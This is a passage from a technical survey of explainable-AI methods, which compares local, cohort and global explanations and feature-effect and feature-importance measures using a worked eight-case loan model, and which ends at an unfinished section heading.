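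A recipient may not understand an explanation even if it is accurate. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who learns that two layers of a network interact, which is too vague to help find a fault. Simplifying an explanation can make it easier to understand, but CERRE notes that this leaves out information that some recipients may need.

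Finally, an explanation should be able to affect what someone does. A designer of a supply-chain tool told Liao and colleagues that users need to know why the system expects a delivery to be late. If the cause is the weather, they can do nothing about it, but they may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call.

Orgad and colleagues want to make this last criterion, which they call actionability, central to research on explaining neural networks. They call research actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards a goal beyond explanation. They assess how concretely the action is specified and how well it has been tested. The test should include a comparison with simpler alternatives. For example, a method that uses a language model's internals to change its behaviour should be compared with rewriting the prompt or training the model further, which often work better.

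Their definition counts only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. This seems too strict for someone checking a model before release. If they find no fault in the explanation's account of the model and approve it as planned, the explanation was still useful, provided that finding a fault would have stopped them.

Another objection is that nobody can predict which findings will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is valuable, and their examples support this. A 2021 study described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory. It didn't recommend a specific action, but later researchers built on it to edit what models had learned.

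An explanation also has to be true, however actionable it is. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the explanations language models write for their own answers are not safe to act on if they are unfaithful. They still see a use for these texts as arguments, such as a list of the evidence for and against a diagnosis. A doctor can check this evidence against the patient regardless of how the model reached its answer, but the list then doesn't serve as an explanation of the model.

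### Review each decision or approve the model

A common view is that people who deal with individual outputs need local explanations, while people responsible for a whole system need global ones. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* assigns local explanations to physicians and global ones to business decision-makers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* (2021) similarly expects people who would be responsible for a system's failure to want global explanations. The argument behind this view can be set out in five steps:

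1. An explanation is useful to someone only if it bears on a decision they have to make.
2. Someone who reviews every output decides, one case at a time, whether to accept it.
3. That decision depends on why the model returned this output, so the reviewer needs a local explanation.
4. Someone who approves a model before it runs unattended makes a single decision about all the cases it will handle, including ones nobody has seen yet.
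5. Explaining some cases leaves the others unexplained, so the approver needs a global explanation.

People who review single cases may need more than local explanations. Suppose that existing customers with high incomes and high debts often fail to repay. The model approves such a customer, and an employee reviews the decision. A local explanation shows that the high income and the customer's history led to the approval, and that the debt made no difference. This is correct, but it does not show that such customers often fail to repay. To know when to overrule the model, the employee needs to know where it errs in general. Designers reported the same need to Liao and colleagues, saying that users of a sales inventory tool would want to concentrate on the cases where its predictions were likely to be wrong.

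Not every reviewer needs a full global explanation. A list of error rates for different groups of customers might be enough. An explanation of the model's behaviour on existing customers would also show why the errors occur, which could help the employee anticipate mistakes in cases the error rates do not cover. Needs also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a doctor who wants an overview when starting to use a system and reasons for individual predictions when treating patients.

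The approver's side of the argument is stronger, but it also has a gap. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing people local explanations for a representative selection of cases so they can judge the whole model. How well this works depends on the selection. In the loan model, the explanations for a refused new customer with a low income and an approved new customer with a high income would both list only debt. An approver who saw only these could conclude that debt alone always determines the decision. Adding existing customers to the selection would correct this, but with a larger model it is harder to know which cases are missing.

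*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) argues that local explanations cannot build trust before a system is in use, because they are available only afterwards. This is true of a customer's own future cases, but a bank can run a model on past or invented applications before release and explain those outputs.

A better test than the person's role is whether their decision depends on cases other than the one in front of them. This test also covers people who neither review every output nor approve the model in advance, such as the supervisors CERRE describes, who watch a running system and can press a stop button if it starts to behave badly. CERRE lists this as a setting for local explanations, limited to the most critical information because time is short. But to recognise that something is wrong, the supervisor also needs to know how the system normally behaves.

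## What makes an explanation global

The reason a model refuses one applicant may also hold for a few similar applicants, for every new customer, or for everyone who applies, so "local" and "global" are two ends of a range. Researchers have made this precise by measuring how much of the data an explanation covers, or by asking whether a set of features determines the output for one input or for all inputs.

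### A region and a rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define a local explanation as a pair. The first part is a region of inputs that contains the input in question. The second is a simple rule that should give the same outputs as the model inside that region. Two numbers describe the pair. If f is the model, g the rule, R the region and z an input drawn at random from the data, then:

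- local loss = the probability that g(z) differs from f(z), given that z lies in R
- local mass = the probability that z lies in R

The local mass is the share of the data that falls in the region. A method usually uses a different region for each input, and its locality is the smallest local mass among those regions.

LIME fits this form because its weighted sum is a rule for inputs near the original. Anchors, a later method by the same researchers, also fits it. Anchors looks for a region where the model almost always returns the same output. The table below gives five such pairs for the refused loan applicant with a low income, high debt and no history as a customer.

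| Region | Rule | Local mass | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants identical to this one | Refuse | 1/8 | 0 |
| Applicants with low income and high debt | Refuse | 1/4 | 0 |
| New customers | Approve unless debt is high | 1/2 | 0 |
| All applicants | Approve unless debt is high | 1 | 1/4 |
| All applicants | The full table of eight cases | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the most local explanation possible, the middle rows are cohort explanations, and the last two rows are global explanations. When the region is the whole input space, the local loss is the share of all inputs that the rule gets wrong, so fidelity is 1 minus the local loss.

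Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg object to both extremes. If the region contains a single input, a rule can be perfect, but it only repeats the output the applicant already knows. If the region contains every input, the rule must be able to replace the model, and then one could discard the model. The second objection is good advice for a lender who finds a simple rule with no loss. It has less force for an auditor, who can't replace the lender's model and still needs to know what it does. A rule with some loss can also be a useful description, even if nobody would want to make decisions with it.

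The region where a local explanation applies can be much smaller than people expect. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to another. Suppose someone explains an output on the outer sphere with a linear rule meant to apply inside a ball around that point. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball holds at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. An applicant might assume that an explanation applies to "people like me" when the region contains no other applicant. Small regions are also hard for outside auditors to check.

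The definition does not fit every method. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, divides a model's output among the features, giving each a score. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that it is unclear which region these scores hold for, or what rule they express. Such scores still have a scope in the looser sense of the set of inputs they describe.

### Between one applicant and everyone

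Cohort explanations are hard to place in classifications that allow only two scopes, global and local. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) notes that one can call them global, by treating the subgroup as its own population, or local, by treating them as a collection of explanations for single patients. Reporting an explanation's local mass avoids this choice.

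*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) presents a method that moves along the whole scale. It starts with all the data and narrows the cohort by requiring more and more features to match those of a target person. It then compares the average output in each cohort with the overall average. For the refused applicant, the steps could look like this:

| Features that must match | Share of applicants | Approved |
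|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| High debt | 1/2 | 25% |
| High debt, new customer | 1/4 | 0% |
| High debt, new customer, low income | 1/8 | 0% |

Requiring a low income in the last step changes nothing, because the model already refuses every new customer with high debt.

The same technique can also work at different scopes. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that learns logical rules to imitate neural networks trained on people's preferences among recipes. The program imitates both the networks' overall behaviour and their behaviour near particular inputs. So the method used often doesn't determine an explanation's scope.

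Some papers use "local" and "global" in an unrelated sense. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), a "local" score measures how sensitive an output is to a feature. Multiplying that score by the feature's value, or by its distance from a reference value, gives a "global" score, which estimates how much the feature changed the output. Both scores concern a single output, so both are local in the usual sense.

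### Features that settle the output

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define scope by logic. A set of features S is a local sufficient reason for an output if fixing those features at their current values fixes the output, whatever values the other features take. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every input. Write (x_S; z) for an input that takes the features in S from x and all other features from z. Then S is:

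- a local sufficient reason for x if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z
- a global sufficient reason if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every x and every z

The loan model approves an existing customer with high income and high debt. Income and customer status together are a local sufficient reason for this decision, because the model approves every existing customer with high income, regardless of debt. These two features do not determine the output for new customers, whose debt also matters. Income and debt do not determine it for applicants with low income and no high debt, who get the loan only if they are new customers. Debt and customer status do not determine it for existing customers, whose income also matters. The only global sufficient reason is therefore all three features together.

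A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the output if their values change. The refused applicant has two minimal contrastive reasons, which are debt alone and the combination of income and customer status. The natural answer to "Why was I refused?" is "High debt", which is a contrastive reason. It is not a sufficient reason, because the model approves some existing customers with high debt.

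Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. If it had nothing in common with some applicant's contrastive reason, one could hold its features fixed and still change the output, which contradicts the definition. A hitting set is a set that overlaps with each of several other sets, and the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set for all the local contrastive reasons. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single number appears in all three, but {2, 4} overlaps with each of them.

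This example only shows what "hitting" means, since {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} would work equally well. But Bassan and colleagues prove that every real model whose output varies has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. This follows because, if changing features 1 and 2 together changes an output, changing them one at a time must change it at one of the two steps. Only one feature changes at that step, so that feature can change an output by itself, and every global sufficient reason has to include it. The minimal global sufficient reason therefore consists of exactly those features that can change some output on their own, and all other features are redundant.

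An input can have more than one minimal local sufficient reason. The refused applicant has two, debt with customer status and debt with income. For some models, the number of minimal reasons for a single input grows almost as fast as the number of possible sets of features. A model can also have more than one minimal global contrastive reason, which must be able to change the output for every input. In the loan model, any two features form a minimal global contrastive reason.

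A minimal global sufficient reason is unique, but it lists only which features the model uses at all, not how it uses them. An auditor learns much less from "income, debt and customer status" than from "income for existing customers, debt for new ones".

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2025) uses a different logical definition, in which a global explanation is a pattern of feature values that guarantees a certain output. For example, "existing customer with high income" guarantees approval, and "new customer with high debt" guarantees refusal. Such patterns are more informative than a list of features without values. However, each of these covers only a quarter of applicants, so by local mass they are cohort explanations. The paper calls such patterns global because they do not start from a particular applicant. A set of patterns that covered all applicants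 would be global by either standard.

### Which scope is harder to compute

It would be natural to expect global explanations to be harder to find, since they have to hold for more inputs. Bassan and colleagues show that this depends on the model. They compare how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason:

| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
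| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The number of steps in a polynomial-time algorithm grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so large problems are usually manageable. The other labels mark problems that have no such algorithm, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest of these.

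A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To explain the result for a single input, an algorithm can calculate how much each feature contributed and pick the largest contributions until the rest can no longer change the result. To explain the classifier across all inputs, the algorithm has to determine whether a feature with a small weight could ever change the result. This is as hard as the subset sum problem, a classic hard problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total.

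For decision trees and neural networks, uniqueness makes the global task easier. An algorithm can start with all the features and discard each one it doesn't need, and the result is the same in any order. In the local case, the order matters, and the algorithm may have to search exponentially many sets. For neural networks, the global task is still hard, but Bassan and colleagues point out that existing tools for verifying networks could do it with about one check per feature.

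Other questions give different results. A feature is necessary for an output if every sufficient reason includes it. In a neural network, checking whether a feature is necessary is easy for one input but hard for all inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature. If each feature has a few possible values, the smallest local sufficient reason is easy to find, but checking whether a feature is redundant for all inputs is hard. If the features are continuous and the functions are smooth curves, both tasks are easy.

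The difficulty of finding a global explanation also depends on how the term is defined. Under the definition that Ordyniak and colleagues use, finding the smallest global explanation of a decision tree is computationally hard, but finding one that can't be shortened by deleting a condition is easy. So the claim that global explanations are easier to find for decision trees holds for lists of features but not for the smallest patterns of values. None of these results measures how hard an explanation is for a person to understand.

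### Reasons that hold most of the time

A global sufficient reason may not make a single mistake on any input, so it often has to include nearly every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax this. They fix a set of features at a person's values, draw the other features at random, and measure the probability that the output stays the same. This gives a local value for the set. Averaging it over all people gives the global value. Here are both for the loan model:

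| Fixed features | Refused applicant | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Income | 75% | 62.5% |
| Debt | 75% | 62.5% |
| Customer status | 50% | 50% |
| Income and debt | 100% | 75% |
| Income and customer status | 50% | 75% |
| Debt and customer status | 100% | 75% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Adding a feature to the set can lower the local value. Someone who knows only that the applicant has a low income should put the probability of refusal at 75%. Learning that the applicant is also a new customer lowers this to 50%, although the model did refuse. Adding a feature never lowers the global value, because extra information can mislead in a single case but not on average. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this holds for every model and call the property monotonicity.

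A simple search algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the value least, as long as the value stays above a chosen threshold. When it can't remove any single feature, monotonicity guarantees that it can't remove a group of them either. For averages over a fixed set of records, this takes polynomial time for any model that computes its outputs quickly, including neural networks. The local version remains hard. The resulting explanation may not be unique. With a threshold of 75%, for example, any two features of the loan model qualify equally.

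Finding the smallest set of features is harder than finding one that cannot be reduced. If the features are independent, adding the most useful feature at each step is guaranteed to produce a global reason close to the smallest size. For global contrastive reasons, the resulting set is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For local reasons, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bound of this kind, even with just one record, unless P = NP.

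*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) objects that in models with many features, a fixed set of records covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A set of features chosen on those records may miss how the model works. Adding one feature at a time can also miss interactions. In the loan model, customer status adds nothing to the global value on its own but raises it by 25 percentage points once income and debt are in the set.

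Their own algorithm limits the number of features, because people can keep only about four or five interacting variables in mind. It runs the model on chosen inputs and breaks the model's behaviour down into contributions from single features and from combinations of features. With high probability, it finds a set of features whose global value is within a chosen margin of the best possible. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it assumes that the features are independent, and its running time grows steeply with the size limit. In tests on neural networks, it found the best set more often than a step-by-step search, especially when the limit allowed more features.

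This makes short global lists of features practical to compute, but the lists still only show which features to look at. Someone who wants to learn what the model does with those features also needs a rule or a table of outputs for each combination of values.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Everything so far has been about a model's behaviour, meaning which outputs it returns for which inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates behavioural interpretability, which studies pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal computations that produce the outputs. An explanation of either kind can be local or global:

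| | Behaviour | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Without high debt, the model would have approved this applicant | The steps the program ran through for this application |
| Global | The table of eight cases | The program checks customer status first, then reads either income or debt |

The table's global description of the mechanism is true of only one possible program. Another program could store the eight cases and look up each applicant's row. It would make the same decisions, so testing their outputs could not distinguish the two.

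*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves the same for neural networks. It compares a network of four units connected in loops with a network in which signals pass along a single chain. When the researchers read the output, both networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Yet the looped network scores 0.28 bits on a measure of how far its parts work as an integrated whole, while the chain scores zero. For any network with loops, there is a network without loops that behaves identically at a chosen moment. A complete global account of a network's behaviour may therefore reveal nothing about its mechanism.

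*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to describe an algorithm that follows the network's internal computation and to locate that algorithm in the network. "Check customer status, then read income or debt" meets only the first requirement until someone finds the units that check the status.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a strict split between the two approaches misleading, because researchers need data on behaviour to come up with plausible mechanisms. This is a fair point about method, since somebody who had never seen the loan model treat new customers differently would have no reason to look for a part that checks customer status. But the two kinds of explanation still make different claims. The regulator who wants to know whom the model refuses needs only the behaviour, while a developer who wants to change one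 part without disturbing the rest needs the mechanism.

### Borderline cases

A decision tree with a million branches can describe exactly how a model behaves and how it works. Its regions and rules cover all inputs, but nobody can read it. Fossemò and colleagues exclude such a tree because they define an explanation as a model of low complexity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar case for local explanations. Writing down every step a network performs on an input is always possible and formally proves that the network returns that output, but the proof is usually too long to be illuminating. It seems best to say that the huge tree is global in scope but fails as an explanation for a human reader. It can still be a source of explanations; for instance, a computer can quickly work out which features the tree uses, however large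 it is.

Averages of local scores are harder to classify as local or global. Researchers often rank features by running SHAP on many inputs and averaging the scores, ignoring their signs. Søgaard is right that summarising many local results does not make a method global. But the ranking describes the whole model, so it is a global explanation and has to be true of the whole model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that it may not be. In the paper's example, the data form a ring and the output clearly depends on both features, yet the SHAP score of one feature is zero at every point of the ring. This can happen because SHAP computes its scores partly from combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs for those combinations can cancel out the feature's effect.

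Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the average also covers those unusual combinations. If a feature's exact SHAP score is zero for all of them, the model does not depend on it. "The whole range of inputs" can therefore mean either the inputs that occur or every combination of values that could be entered. Anyone giving a global explanation should state which it covers.

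Accuracy figures concern the whole model, but they measure how often its outputs are correct, not what the outputs depend on. Two loan models could both be right about 90% of borrowers while one relied on income and the other on postcode. Approval rates, by contrast, describe the outputs themselves. "The model approves half of all new customers" accurately describes behaviour across a cohort, but it is a very limited explanation.

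A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, development and test results. Ma's survey lists model cards among global explanations because it counts anything that helps users understand an AI system, which would also include a user manual. Under the narrower definition, whether a model card qualifies depends on its contents. A statement that the model assesses existing customers by income and new customers by debt is a global explanation, whereas a statement that it is intended for small consumer loans is guidance on its use.

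The list of inputs on a model card lies in between. In one experiment Ma describes, participants learned whether an income-prediction model had taken marital status into account. If a model never receives marital status, changing only that entry in a person's record cannot change the output for anyone. But a model can receive a feature and ignore it, so the list of inputs sets an upper limit on the features in the global sufficient reason. Even if marital status is not on the list, the output may depend on it indirectly, because other features may reveal whether someone is married.

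A description of the training data covers where a model came from, but it cannot establish how the model behaves, because developers can train very different models on the same records. It can explain the model's behavior once somebody has found out what that behavior is. In the pneumonia case, the model assigned low risk to patients with asthma, and the history of aggressive treatment explained why it had learned to do so. Someone who read only a summary of the hospital records might never have thought to check for this.

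## Summaries of how features affect a model's output

A full table of outputs is practical only for very small models, so the most widely used global explanations summarise one feature at a time. Some show a feature's effect (how the model's output changes as the feature changes), usually as a curve. Others give a feature's importance, a single number for how much the model relies on it. Every such summary loses information, and the loan model is small enough to show what is lost.

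### Feature effects

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. A model's partial dependence on income is the average output it would give if everyone had the same income. To find it for an income of €20,000, an analyst enters €20,000 in every record, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other incomes gives a curve. For feature j, a value v and n records:

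PD_j(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of record i)

If every applicant had a low income, the loan model would approve only new customers without high debt, who are a quarter of applicants. If every applicant had a high income, it would also approve all existing customers, for a total of three quarters. Partial dependence therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.75 for income. For debt, it falls from 0.75 to 0.25. For customer status, it stays at 0.5, because the model approves half of existing customers (those with high income) and half of new ones (those without high debt).

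Entering the same value in every record can create people who do not exist, such as an 18-year-old with forty years of work experience. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which change each record only slightly:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of records in each.
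2. For each record, run the model with the feature at the top of its interval and again with it at the bottom, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero.

Before the final shift, the formula is:

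ALE_j(v) = Σ over intervals k up to v of the average of [f(top of k, other features) − f(bottom of k, other features)]

Averaging the outputs for people who really do earn about €20,000 would also avoid unrealistic records, but these people may be younger than average, in which case the curve would mix the effect of age with that of income. In ALE, both runs for a record use the same age, so the effect of age itself cancels out. ALE also needs less computation, because it runs the model twice per record, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points takes 50 runs per record.

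A yes/no feature has only one interval, from "no" to "yes". In the loan model, ALE therefore rises by 0.5 for income, falls by 0.5 for debt and does not change for customer status, just like partial dependence. Both methods measure changes in the output without using data on who repaid, so they cannot show whether a feature makes the model more accurate.

### Feature importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when an analyst shuffles one column of the data. Shuffling the income column, for example, gives applicants each other's incomes, so the column contains the same values as before but no longer carries information about who repays. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

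Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply this idea to any kind of model. They divide the error after shuffling by the error before, and note that one could subtract instead. Their estimate averages over all pairings of one person's income with another person's remaining features, so it does not depend on a single random shuffle.

Suppose the loan model is right about every applicant. Shuffling income changes its value for half of the applicants, but this reverses the decision only for existing customers, so the error rises from 0 to 25%. Shuffling debt also raises the error to 25%, because debt matters only for new customers. Switching customer status reverses the decision for the half of applicants who have both high income and high debt, or neither. Shuffling changes the status of half of them, so the error again rises to 25%. If the model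 were wrong about 10% of applicants, with its errors spread evenly, shuffling any one feature would raise the error to 30%.

This importance is specific to one model. Another model may be just as accurate but rely on different features, so Fisher and colleagues also calculate the lowest and highest importance a feature has among all models of a chosen type that predict almost as well as a reference model. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, by using models that approximate its scores. They concluded that race and sex are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This assumes that at least one of their models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

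In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP uses them to divide up the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and noting how much each one changes the expected output. The size of the change depends on what is already known, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

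φ_j = Σ over sets S of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features, and S is any set of features that does not include j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. In the version of SHAP that most software uses, v(S) is the average output when the features in S have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the data.

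For the refused applicant, revealing the high debt lowers the expected output by 0.25 if customer status is still unknown and by 0.5 if it is known. Each happens in three of the six orders, so debt's Shapley value is the average, −0.375. The table gives the Shapley values for all eight cases. In each row, they add up to the output (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) minus the average output of 0.5.

| Income | High debt | Customer | Output | Value for income | Value for debt | Value for status |
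|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | no | existing | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| low | yes | existing | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| high | no | existing | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| high | yes | existing | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| low | no | new | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| low | yes | new | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| high | no | new | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| high | yes | new | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
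| **Mean absolute value** | | | | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.125** |

The refused applicant, in the sixth row, has a Shapley value of −0.125 for income, although the model ignores the incomes of new customers. This happens because income comes before customer status in some orders, and at that point the applicant could still be an existing customer. A feature can therefore have a nonzero Shapley value even if changing it would not change the decision.

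The last row averages the absolute values to give a global measure. If the signs were kept, all three averages would be zero. Like partial dependence, this measure describes the model's output, so it would be the same even if every decision were wrong.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide up accuracy instead. Here v(S) is the amount by which the model's error falls when it can use the features in S, compared with predicting the average for everyone. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and a loan model that is always right has no error, so SAGE divides 0.25 among the features. Customer status reduces the error by nothing if it is added first, by 0.0625 if it is added second and by 0.125 if it is added last. Its share is the average, 0.0625,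 which is a quarter of the total. Income and debt get about 0.094 each.

Considering every set of features has advantages over two simpler tests. Removing one feature at a time makes two duplicate features both look unimportant, because whichever one remains supplies the same information. Testing each feature alone underrates features that help mainly in combination with others, such as customer status in the loan model.

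### Why the methods disagree

The methods give customer status very different ratings:

| Method | What it measures | Income | Debt | Customer status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Average output | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| ALE | Accumulated changes in output | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy | 25 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | Contribution to output | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
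| SAGE | Contribution to accuracy | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.0625 |

None of these figures is a mistake. To see where they come from, write +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", with I for high income, D for high debt and N for new customer. The loan model is then:

output = 0.5 + ¼I − ¼D − ¼(I × N) − ¼(D × N)

The products are interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Customer status appears only in products. Partial dependence averages over the other features, which cancels the products, so it shows no effect for customer status. Permutation importance counts the full contribution of every term that contains a feature. Each feature appears in two terms and all the terms are the same size, so the three features get equal importance scores.

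Shapley values split each product equally between its two features. Income therefore gets its own term plus half of one product, while customer status gets half of each of two products. The SAGE values for income and customer status are in the same ratio, 1.5 to 1. The mean absolute Shapley value for customer status is only half that for income, because its two half-products cancel out for half of the applicants.

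The methods also measure different things. Partial dependence shows that the lender would approve the same share of applicants if all of them were new customers. Permutation importance shows how often the model would be wrong if someone shuffled customer status among the applicants. Mean absolute Shapley values show how much status contributes to individual outputs, on average, when credit for interactions is divided among the features involved.

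Relying on a summary that answers the wrong question can lead to bad decisions. A lender who saw the flat partial dependence might delete customer status from the data, but then even the best possible model using only income and debt would get a quarter of these decisions wrong. Shapley values are not always a safe guide to deletion either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the fairness rules behind Shapley values do not lead to a good selection of features.

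### Finding hidden interactions

One way to find interactions is to draw the individual curves before averaging them. Each curve shows how the output for one person would change if only the chosen feature changed, and their average is the partial dependence curve. In the loan model, becoming a new customer changes the output from refusal to approval for someone with low income and no high debt, from approval to refusal for someone with high income and high debt, and not at all for everyone else. These curves explain why the average is flat, but they do not show which features separate the groups, and the plot can be hard to read with thousands of records.

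Friedman and Popescu introduced a numerical check, the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It compares the model with what the model would be if the feature did not interact with anything. In that case, the output would equal the feature's partial dependence plus the joint partial dependence on all the other features, after shifting every function to an average of zero. The H-statistic measures what remains:

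H²_j = Σ(f − PD_j − PD_others)² / Σf²

H² is 0.5 for customer status, so interactions involving it account for half of the variance in the loan model's output. H² is 0.25 for both income and debt.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) note in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that nobody has established what counts as a high value of H². *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes a comparison that Friedman and Popescu suggested to help with this. An analyst generates artificial datasets without interactions, fits a new model to each and calculates its H². If the original model's H² is well above the range of these values, it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may still be too small to matter.

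Herbinger and colleagues go further and divide the inputs into regions, each with its own effect curves. Their method, GADGET, works like a decision tree. At each step it uses the split that makes the individual curves within each region as similar in shape as possible. In data on bicycle rentals, the model's predictions follow one pattern over the day on working days and another on days off. The overall curve matches neither pattern, but splitting the data into working days and days off reveals both.

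In the loan model, the best split is by customer status. Among existing customers, the partial dependence curve for income rises from 0 to 1, and debt has no effect. Among new customers, the curve for debt falls from 1 to 0, and income has no effect. These regional curves are cohort explanations, and together they recover the model's full rule. Larger models may need many regions, each with a curve for every feature, which can leave the reader with hundreds of plots.

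### Inputs that never occur

In the loan model, every combination of features is equally common. In most real data, features are correlated, so changing one while keeping the rest fixed can produce impossible records. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of shuffling pregnancy status in data that include gender, which creates pregnant men. The training data contain no such records, so the model's outputs for them are extrapolations.

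Simulations show how correlation between features can distort permutation importance. The simulated data came from a formula with ten features, five of which had equal weight, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Permutation importance for neural networks and random forests ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

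A simpler simulation shows the cause. The outcome depends on only one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature is closely correlated with it. The random forest's predictions correctly don't depend on the irrelevant feature in areas with data, but they partly do in areas without any. Shuffling moves many records into those empty areas, which makes the irrelevant feature appear to matter.

Apley found the same problem in partial dependence. In one test, a decision tree learned the formula x₁ + x₂² from 200 records in which the two features were nearly equal. The ALE curves came close to the correct straight line and parabola, while the partial dependence curves were far off because they relied on the tree's predictions where there were no data. However, ALE can avoid large changes only if a feature has many possible values, because a yes/no feature such as pregnancy has a single interval that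 covers the whole change.

Averages of Shapley values can have the same problem, because SHAP also combines one person's feature values with those of others. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) explained a regression model of Boston house prices that included interactions between pairs of features and predicted well. For a house worth $8,800, with a predicted price of $6,000, SHAP gave the tax rate a Shapley value of $448,000. One of the invented houses in the calculation had a predicted price of −$1 million.

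A common remedy is to restrict the shuffling so that new values remain plausible given a person's other features. Borgonovo and colleagues predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, after converting the data to a scale that keeps the results within the observed range. In the Boston model, this lowered the importance of a zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. Their method is guaranteed to preserve the relationships between features only if these follow a statistical form called a Gaussian copula. Extrapolation had a much smaller overall effect on their neural network and random forest, so the severity of the problem depends on the model.

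Hooker and Mentch recommend another remedy, which is to remove or shuffle the feature and then train a new model. In their bicycle rental data, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but unimportant after retraining, perhaps because other features carry much of the same information. Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models does not measure how much either relies on a feature. This objection matters for audits. If postcode largely duplicates income, a new model might do just as well without it, but the lender's existing model could still be refusing people because of where they live.

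Restricting inputs to realistic combinations can also mislead. Covert and colleagues define SAGE so that missing features vary only as they do among people with the same known values. Under this definition, a feature the model never uses can receive importance because it carries information about one the model does use. In practice, their algorithm lets missing features vary regardless of the known values, which reflects the model's workings better but brings back the unrealistic inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two approaches often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated.

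The right choice depends on whether the explanation is about the model or the data. Unrestricted changes are better for testing whether a model uses a feature at all, which is why the column shuffling that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed for SHAP deliberately includes unusual combinations of feature values. Restricted changes or retraining are better for testing whether the feature adds information that the others lack.

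### Sampling error and direction
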